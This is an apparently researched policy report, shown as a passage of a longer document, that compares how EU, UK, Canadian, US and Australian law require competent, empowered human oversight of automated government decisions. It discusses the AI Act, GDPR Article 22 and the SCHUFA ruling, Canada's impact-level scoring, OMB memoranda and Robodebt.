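Two kinds of document could fill in the missing detail. The first is guidelines from the European Commission. The original Act called for guidelines on Article 14, and the Omnibus added Article 26, so they should now cover the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others, when it writes them.

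The second is European standards. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. But the European Union describes these standards as technical solutions for providers, so a standard on oversight would mainly help suppliers comply with Article 14. A municipality that wants to know how many days of training Marta needs is more likely to find the answer in guidelines. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*, whose explanation of the legal requirements also follows Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

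In July 2026, standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule, so the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The grace period also covers new copies of an existing type and model, so a municipality could install a benefits system in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and have until August 2030 to give it a qualified overseer.

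### Who is fined

Once the duties apply, the provider is at fault if it sold a system that nobody could oversee effectively, and the municipality is at fault if it assigned an unqualified person to oversee the system or gave that person no authority. For most breaches of this kind, EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not fine Marta for missing an error, though her employer might discipline her under national law.

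The municipality might also avoid a fine, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The same failure could lead to a large fine in one country and only a warning in another. Article 27, on impact assessments, is also not among the provisions whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million. Penalties for a missing or careless assessment therefore depend on the general rules that each country writes for other infringements.

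Still, unlike New Zealand's Framework, the Act provides forums in Bovens's sense. People can complain to the market surveillance authority, and they have a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. If the municipality refuses an application, the applicant could use that right to find out what part the system played.

### Can people do what the Act expects?

Articles 14 and 26 are based on the assumption that a suitable person, properly trained and supported, can catch the system's mistakes, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene when they notice them, and introduce errors and biases of their own, and that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible. In an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, human overseers did not reliably prevent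 discrimination by AI. If the same is true in the municipality, it could train Marta, give her full authority and comply with Article 26(2), and still wrongly refuse people.

A defender of the Act can answer that it relies on more than Marta's abilities. Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider, who must design a system that people can oversee "effectively". If trained caseworkers regularly miss its errors, the product is defective, however good their training was. The Act also sets separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and treats oversight as a safeguard particularly for the risks that remain after those. On this reading, Article 14(4) lists abilities that the provider's design must make possible, so the provider cannot simply blame the overseer for lacking them.

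This seems right about who should bear the blame, but it works only if someone finds out whether oversight is effective, and the Act does not define "effectively". Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A supplier could aim for the first level while a municipality assumes it has bought the second. The provision on automation bias has a similar gap. It is meant to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but a tired overseer can be aware of it and still accept a bad recommendation.

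Suppliers will also do much of the checking themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, so the company that sold Marta's system decides whether it meets Article 14. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the stop button exists and that Marta attended her training, while an experiment could add applications with known errors to her workload and count how many she catches. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires such an experiment, and a supplier has little reason to pay for one unless its customers require it in the contract.

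## Data protection law in the EU and the UK: when a person's involvement counts

A municipality could comply with the AI Act and still refuse an application that no official had read. The main obstacle to such a refusal is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

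Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a refusal only if the caseworker did not genuinely take part in it. If Marta did take part, the municipality only has to follow the rest of the GDPR. If she did not, the refusal is unlawful unless it falls under one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, the applicant has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the third, because it does not grant benefits by contract and people who need the money can hardly refuse consent.

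### More than a token gesture

An agency could try to avoid these conditions by having a clerk approve every output with one click. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than token, and the overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

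Lord Sales used the same words about authority and competence in his lecture. New Zealand's phrase "appropriate authority and capability" is very similar, though this may be a coincidence.

The Working Party's version is more useful because it specifies what the authority is for, so a clerk who can only pass a concern to her manager does not meet the test. It is also more useful because a decision that fails the test may be unlawful, whereas New Zealand's Framework is voluntary. But the Working Party did not define competence either.

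### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. Lawyers usually call the judgment *SCHUFA*, after the private German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and passes the resulting score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. After the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint,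 OQ went to court, and the German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

Public agencies use SCHUFA's defence when they say that a system only advises and an official signs off. The CJEU rejected it after working through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone.
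- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- **The decision must affect the person significantly.** The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role, even though a bank formally decided.

The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so. It added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, keep or end a contract. It did not decide whether SCHUFA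 had broken the law, because the German court still had to determine whether national legislation authorised the scoring.

According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the least clear of the three conditions was whether a score could be a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court might therefore rule differently on a score that lenders treated as one factor among many.

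### What the ruling means for an official who signs off

Suppose Marta's municipality buys a fraud risk score from a private company, and its caseworkers refuse almost everyone who scores above 80. SCHUFA concerned private contracts, but the same reasoning suggests that the company makes an automated decision when it produces the score, even if Marta signs each refusal. The company would then need a legal basis for its scoring, and applicants could demand an explanation from it.

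The position is less certain if the municipality built the system itself. The Court stressed the gap that arises when three parties are involved, and here there are only two. But the Working Party's test could lead to the same result, because a caseworker who never influences the outcome is not meaningfully involved in the decision.

Still, officials who nearly always follow a score may have reviewed it carefully, as may the New Zealand staff who made few edits to their draft letters. The CJEU did not have to address this problem because it took the German court's findings as given.

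The ruling also limits what governments can authorise. The CJEU held that a national law permitting automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the result. It must also require appropriate statistical methods and steps to reduce errors. An EU government could not let its welfare ministry automate "any decision" and add these safeguards later.

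### Explanations and a large fine

In February 2025, the CJEU returned to trade secrecy, which SCHUFA had relied on, in case C-203/22. It held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. According to Rijo, an organisation that claims trade secrecy must submit the claim to the competent authority or court and cannot use it to refuse an answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

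This makes it harder for an agency to use its supplier as an excuse for not explaining a decision. If a rejected applicant asks how a purchased system reached its result, the municipality has to be able to find out. An official who cannot obtain that information herself will also struggle to show that she considered all the relevant data.

Regulators have also begun to enforce the involvement test. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, and that the authority found no meaningful human involvement. Deactivated drivers could lose their income. *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's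 article on the legal news site Mondaq, says the authority accepted that Uber could have used human review, but only if the review was effective and could change the outcome. Uber has appealed and disputes the findings and the size of the fine.

### The UK's new test

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

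Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. With this change, Parliament put into statute an idea that had appeared mainly in guidance. To judge whether someone's involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

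The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until it became the Information Commission in September 2026, published draft guidance in March 2026 on when a person's involvement counts. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, lists what a reviewer needs. On authority, the reviewer should look at the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion to alter it. On capability, the reviewer should have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

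The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so if an agency checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen count as automated. The review must also come before the agency applies the decision, and the agency should record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

This is much more specific than the New Zealand Framework or Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but it still leaves out how much time a reviewer needs. The new list also omits the ICO's earlier view, recorded in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. The ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they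 had genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition helps to separate careless reviewers from careful ones who happen to agree with the system.

The 2026 criteria are provisional. The consultation closed in May, and on 13 November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code will probably not take effect before 2027.

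The draft could leave some benefit claimants without protection. The ICO does not treat every automated result as a decision, because it thinks a decision involves evaluating personal information, not just applying a rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A system that suspends a benefit whenever a caregiver misses a deadline, as New Zealand's now does, arguably only applies such a rule. If so, the safeguards for automated decisions would not cover the caregiver, even though losing the payment could affect her far more than many results based on a complicated score. The ICO might well reject that reading, since it lists refusing a benefit among decisions with legal effects, but the draft does not settle the point.

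### Does the UK change loosen protection?

The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Most automated decisions no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions. An agency needs an ordinary lawful basis, such as carrying out a public task. It must also tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

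The main objection is that this moves the work of catching wrong decisions from the agency to the citizen. Under the old rule, an agency that wanted to stay outside Article 22 had a reason to give an official a real part in the decision before it took effect. Now it can remove the official and wait for complaints. People who are ill, poor or unfamiliar with the system are the least likely to complain, and some of them will not realise that the decision was wrong. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues more broadly that individuals should not carry the burden of recognising and challenging unlawful government AI systems.

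The government can reply that the four safeguards are compulsory and that a right to human review is worth more than a nominal reviewer who approves everything. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), written for its guidance, does refer to evidence that organisations had implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently. UK law also still limits what companies can do. The law firm Mills & Reeve warns in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK.

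The 2025 Act leaves some claimants better protected than others. Stricter conditions still apply when a decision uses special category data, such as health information, so a disability benefits office cannot automate as freely as a housing office that uses only income and rent records. Public bodies must also still answer Lord Sales's question of whether they have the legal power to let a machine decide. But a housing applicant's case may now reach an official only after the council has refused it.

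### Who answers for the system

Both versions of the law concern a person's part in a particular decision. Marta could read every file carefully and pass the involvement test even if the system recommended refusing applicants with irregular incomes twice as often as it should. Article 22 does not require anyone to check the results across all applications, where such a pattern would show up, or to have the power to switch the system off.

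The GDPR makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, answerable for the processing. Under Article 5(2), it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. A data protection authority can investigate and impose consequences, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense. But the actor answering to it is the municipality as a whole, which could satisfy the authority without naming the official who chose the system, accepted its error rate and kept it running.

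In 2024 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, a UK ethics body, held a seminar where participants discussed the algorithm used to produce A level exam grades in 2020. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024) records the comment that people had offloaded accountability onto the algorithm, although decision-makers had been told what it would do and had chosen to use it. A test of whether a person was involved in each pupil's grade would not have covered the decision to use the algorithm. Participants also saw a risk that people with authority over a system would become more remote from those it affects.

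In a call for evidence opened in October 2026, the UK regulator suggested that organisations register each AI agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The suggestion is not yet a rule, and the regulator has not proposed the same for the scoring systems that councils and benefits offices already use.

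## Canada and the United States: stricter duties for higher-impact decisions

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes the assistant deputy minister who runs a programme, or another person the head of the department names, responsible for the scoring systems that programme uses. Assistant deputy ministers rank just below a department's top civil servant, so the person responsible should usually be senior enough to change or abandon a system. Australian agencies must also name accountable officials for AI.

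Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It sorts systems into four impact levels and sets stricter requirements for departments at higher levels. The US government also expects more of agencies when a decision could do more harm, but it uses a single high-impact category and lets each agency judge how much oversight is enough.

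### Which Canadian systems the Directive covers

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets the rules for running the public service. The April 2023 text, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Directive therefore covers decision support, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision.

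Canada's Directive covers systems that are in use, not just in testing, and that help make administrative decisions about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore can't escape it by claiming that a clerk checks everything. This avoids a weakness in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives European agencies a reason to exaggerate an official's part in a decision.

### From a questionnaire to a level

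The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of these points come from questions about data, up to 52 from questions about the system's effects, and up to 62 from questions about the project, the software and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department will reduce the risks, for example through audit trails, privacy protections and a process for challenging decisions.

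If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. Scores up to 25% are Level I (little or no impact), scores above 25% and up to 50% are Level II (moderate impact), scores above 50% and up to 75% are Level III (high impact), and scores above 75% are Level IV (very high impact).

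Suppose a department wants a system that recommends whether to keep paying someone a disability benefit. The department's answers add up to 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, which is Level III. If it also earns 62 of the 77 points available for reducing risk, just over 80%, a 15% deduction lowers the score to 83.3 points, or 49%, which is Level II.

The drop matters because, under the 2023 text, a person must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Because of its good answers about privacy and audit trails, the department could stop payments without an official looking at the case. The same could happen with any project that has between about 87 and 99 risk points. An audit trail helps a claimant only after something has gone wrong, though there is a reasonable argument for rewarding departments that manage risks well.

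Because of the weighting, the level depends heavily on matters other than the harm a wrong decision could do. A system that scored the maximum on every question about its effects and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, or Level II, though no real system would score like that. A department can also earn the deduction without any points for consultation, because the questions on other safeguards are worth 67 points.

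The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But the same rule could understate risk on the risk questions, where a department that knows little about where its data came from could score lower than one that investigated and found problems.

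Still, a fixed formula makes departments answer the same questions, and publication lets outsiders dispute the answers. The department fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, to check that the result matches the system it built. It must name the responsible assistant deputy minister and state whether the project needs new legal authority, which is the question Lord Sales thought agencies should ask first.

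### What each level requires

The Directive's appendix sets out the requirements for each level. In the 2023 text, the four that bear most on oversight were:

| Level | Human involvement | Expert review | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not required in individual decisions | None | None | No approval required |
| II | Not required in individual decisions | At least one expert | Documentation on the system's design and functions | No approval required |
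| III | Specific points at which people intervene, and a person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Documentation and completed training courses | Deputy head |
| IV | The same as Level III | At least two experts | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Treasury Board |

If the disability benefit system stayed at Level III, the deputy head, who is the department's top civil servant, would have to approve it. Caseworkers would have to complete courses on it, and one of them would have to make each final decision. At Level IV the ministers on the Treasury Board would have to approve it, so politicians who answer to Parliament would be responsible for the system before it affected anyone. At Level I the department could stop payments automatically, with no expert review and no staff training.

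For Levels II and III, the reviewer can be a qualified expert from any level of government, a university or college academic, a researcher from a relevant non-governmental organisation, a specialist contractor or an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies. Level IV requires two reviewers, and government experts qualify only if they come from one of four federal bodies, including Statistics Canada and the National Research Council. At Levels II to IV, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

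The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch, but it does not have to follow the advice. The 2023 list also does not exclude experts employed by the department itself, and a contractor may hope for more work from the department whose system it reviews. Reviewers may add expertise that the department lacks, but they can't stop it from launching a weak system.

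The Directive is clearer about the purpose of training, which must teach staff enough about a system's design, function and implementation "to review, explain and oversee its operations". An agency can test for this more easily than for New Zealand's "appropriate capability", for example by asking caseworkers to explain a recommendation. But the appendix requires only that staff complete courses, and a caseworker could finish a course and still miss the system's errors.

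The rule on human decisions has the same gap. The 2023 text does not set a minimum time per case or state which records the caseworker must see, so a caseworker who approved two hundred recommendations an hour would still formally be making the final decision in each case.

### The 2025 amendments

The Canadian government amended the Directive again on 24 June 2025, so some of these requirements have probably changed. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments aimed to strengthen senior-level accountability, improve testing and monitoring, and make systems more transparent, but that summary doesn't give their wording.

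The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would require the assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II, so that no system could start without a senior official's agreement. It would also extend training to every level and to everyone who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system. At Levels III and IV, this training would recur and cover technical aspects of the system.

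The draft would also have people take part in quality assurance at Levels I and II and be able to override the system's decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would review its recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" before a person made the final decision. This comes closer to defining authority and capability, since it includes a power to override and states the purpose of the review.

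Another proposal required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use those records to find and correct faults. If caseworkers kept overriding the disability benefit system for claimants with fluctuating conditions, the owner could see a pattern that no single file would show. Before launch, the assistant deputy minister would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent.

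The government may have altered these proposals before adopting the final text, but at least one seems to have survived. The current instructions for the questionnaire require departments to approve each updated assessment as well as review it. The draft proposed this requirement, which was not in the 2023 text.

### What departments have published

Canadian departments publish their assessments, whereas New Zealand's agencies have published almost none. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes one released in January 2022 covering a tool for sorting overseas visitor visa applications, and one released in April 2024 covering an AI assistant for a backlog of public servants' pay cases. It also has assessments for privately sponsored refugee applications and a hiring pilot.

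Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rated the pay assistant Level II while it was still at the design stage. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the Treasury Board Secretariat's own hiring pilot gives it 33 risk points and a score of 28 after the deduction, which put it at the lower Level I under an older version of the tool. Level I required no expert review and allowed decisions without direct human involvement.

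Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, systems that rank job applicants are generally high-risk. Someone may still have looked at the candidates despite the Level I rating, and a small pilot may do less harm than a system that screens every applicant. But the Canadian rules would not have required anyone to look, even though a bad evaluation could deny someone a job.

A workload tool for Employment Insurance, Canada's benefit for people who lose their jobs, also received a Level I rating. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool records 30 risk points and no deduction. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file, so, as with New Zealand's automated benefit reviews, this protects only the people who ask.

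In an assessment of triage tools that sort applications into groups using rules written by staff, Canada's immigration department stated that officers make every final decision, must review all relevant information on file and are trained not to let the triage results influence them (IRCC, 2023). The user manual for officers states that the groups are administrative and give no guidance on how risky an applicant is.

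These are sensible precautions if officers can see which group an application belongs to. But telling people to ignore information they have seen is a weak defence against automation bias. The department could protect applicants more reliably by hiding the group from the officer who decides. To test the training, it could give officers similar applications with different triage results and compare their decisions.

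Published assessments also cannot show how many departments comply, because a department that skips the assessment publishes nothing. The federal government now maintains a public register of its AI uses, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). Comparing the register with the published assessments could reveal some missing assessments, though the Directive will not cover every AI use on the register.

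Departments also score their own systems. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that similar tools from Dubai and Ghana rely on self-assessment too. The Secretariat oversees compliance and may request evidence, but the department knows far more about its system and has an interest in a low score.

The consequences for a department that breaks the rules are also uncertain. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to use any measure available under the Financial Administration Act and referred to consequences for individuals as well as institutions. The consultation draft deleted this section, possibly because other rules already cover non-compliance. In the law journal *Lex Electronica*, Mabkhout argues that government directives are not truly legally binding, citing this one as an example. If so, a claimant whose department skipped an assessment might struggle to win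 on that ground alone.

### The American rules: M-24-10 and M-25-21

In the United States, the equivalent rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, OMB directs agencies to adopt AI faster while applying minimum safeguards to high-impact uses. The memorandum replaced M-24-10, which OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024.

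AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such decisions can include who gets a government benefit. The definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an American agency, like a Canadian department, cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

A US agency may be able to avoid the stricter duties by arguing that an AI output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. If an investigator considers a fraud score together with bank records and an interview, the agency could conclude that the score was only one factor among several. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice could rely on another court's findings about how much a score mattered, but a US agency makes the first judgement about how much its own staff relied on one.

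Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Operators need enough training to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Oversight, intervention and accountability must suit the use, and where practicable the system should have a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

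"Suitable" is as vague as New Zealand's "appropriate", so an agency could settle for a manager who reads a monthly report. But M-25-21 binds agencies, unlike the New Zealand Framework, and it applies the word to a defined category of decisions.

M-24-10 gave agencies somewhat more direction. It divided the most consequential uses into rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Agencies had to identify the decisions that a system could not make without additional human oversight, and their training had to cover automation bias. Where practicable, people subject to rights-impacting AI could opt out and have a human handle their case instead. M-25-21 kept much of this structure but dropped the opt-out and the explicit duty to identify decisions needing additional oversight.

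The first memorandum gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put the minimum practices in place. The second gave them until 3 April 2026 to document that they had done so. Unless it has a waiver, an agency must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

### Chief AI Officers and waivers

Under both memoranda, each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who coordinates its use of AI, promotes adoption and manages the risks. In large agencies the officer also sits on an AI governance board led by the deputy secretary, usually the agency's second most senior official. Neither role involves reviewing individual cases.

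The Chief AI Officer can waive minimum practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must assess the system's risks in context and conclude in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB.

The first ground is easy to defend when, for example, an emergency agency skips public consultation on a flood-mapping tool because the delay would leave people in danger. The second ground concerns the agency's own work, and an agency with a large backlog might consider almost any slow safeguard an unacceptable impediment. The official who judges this is also responsible for increasing the agency's use of AI.

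The closest Canadian counterpart is the departmental chief data officer, who should lead on AI adoption according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*. The guide does not give data officers the power to waive the Directive. It advises departments not to invest in technology until they have the capacity to understand, develop and maintain the project. Few other rules or guidelines in either country connect buying a system with being able to oversee it, although departments are free to ignore this advice.

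### Who can stop a system after launch?

In April 2026, the month of the American deadline, the lawyer Arthur Sidney criticised the federal government for neglecting the people who might need to stop an AI system. In a Nextgov commentary, *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, he argued that a system can pass legal review and meet every purchasing requirement but still go wrong later, when staff rely on it in ways its approvers did not expect. The agency then needs someone who can halt it without first consulting lawyers, technicians and several managers.

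Sidney proposed three remedies. Agencies should give someone an explicit right to halt a system or narrow its use. They should record who approved it, on what conditions, what changed and who chose to continue. Their contracts should secure access to logs, test information and notice of changes, because otherwise the supplier may control what the agency can find out. He argued for these measures without naming any agency or system or giving figures, so his article is not evidence of how many agencies lack them.

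The Canadian Directive already meets part of the third demand. Under the 2023 text, when a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases, and to authorise outsiders to do so. The draft's record of overrides would help meet the second. On the first, Canada has specified who may start a system much more clearly than who may stop one. The assistant deputy minister can presumably stop a system, but the 2023 text does not set out how a caseworker's warning should reach that person or how quickly they must act.

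A defender of the American approach could reply that OMB cannot know what oversight suits every part of the federal government. A benefits office may need a person to decide every refusal, while a system that detects dangerous faults in machinery may need to act before anyone can respond. Requiring a human decision can also make results worse if the reviewer adds errors, and approval by a minister or top official may become a formality when they lack the time or knowledge to examine the system. An agency that knows its own work could design better oversight than a single rule for every Level III system.

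This is a good argument for letting agencies choose the form of oversight. It is a weaker reason to leave the power to stop a system undefined, because staff in a benefits office need to know whom to call about as much as staff in an air traffic control centre do. Someone also needs to check how agencies use their discretion. OMB could ask an agency to show that its reviewers catch errors, but the minimum practice on oversight does not set a standard for how many they should catch.

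Stopping a system also requires another way to do the work. If the disability benefit system were the only way to process claims, switching it off could delay payments to thousands of people, which would give an official a strong reason to leave it running. The 2023 text required Canadian departments to have recovery strategies and continuity plans in case higher-impact systems became unavailable. The consultation draft omitted that requirement, perhaps because Canada's separate security rules also deal with continuity.

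## Australia: Robodebt, named officials and the aged care assessment tool

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against people on welfare between 2015 and 2019, although government lawyers had warned about its central calculation before it began. Nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so until people took the government to court. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on it in 2023. In 2025 the federal health department introduced an aged care assessment tool that sets funding levels assessors are not allowed to change.

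### How Robodebt produced its debts

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. The tax office often has only the total an employer paid someone over a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the scheme would demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to.

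Before Robodebt, a mismatch of this kind only started an inquiry. A compliance officer examined the file and could ask the employer for payslips. Under the online system launched in 2016, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes for a job she had left years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the system calculated a debt from the average, and no official checked what she had earned each fortnight.

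A person's average income cannot show that the government overpaid them in a particular fortnight, so it was not a legal basis for the debts. The government conceded this in November 2019 in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, and later settled a class action. It had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission made findings against ministers as well as officials. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, for failing to act on information about its illegality. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

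The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he examined Robodebt in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

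Robodebt had a forum in Bovens's sense while it was running. The Ombudsman asked questions, an official misled him, and the scheme went on for two more years. An outside body can only judge the conduct it finds out about, which is one reason the Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish more.

The Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted its recommendations, in full or in principle.

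Neither of these recommendations requires a person to decide each case or have the power to change an output. They would still have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who saw the averaging rule could have found the flaw with basic arithmetic.

### Naming an owner for each use of AI

The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology rules for the federal government, has tried to clarify who answers for new systems. Its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, required agencies to designate accountable officials, who were responsible for implementing the policy, reporting new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency and serving as their agency's contact point. They were not responsible for individual uses of AI, so an official could do everything the role required while nobody in particular was responsible for a tool that assessed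 benefit claims.

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025. It keeps the accountable officials and adds an accountable use case owner, a named system owner for each use of AI within the policy's scope. Agencies must also assess the impact of these uses and list them in an internal register shared with the Digital Transformation Agency. If a tool starts refusing people wrongly, an auditor should be able to look up its owner. For Robodebt, by contrast, the NACC needed a report of more than 400 pages to establish what a handful of people had known and done.

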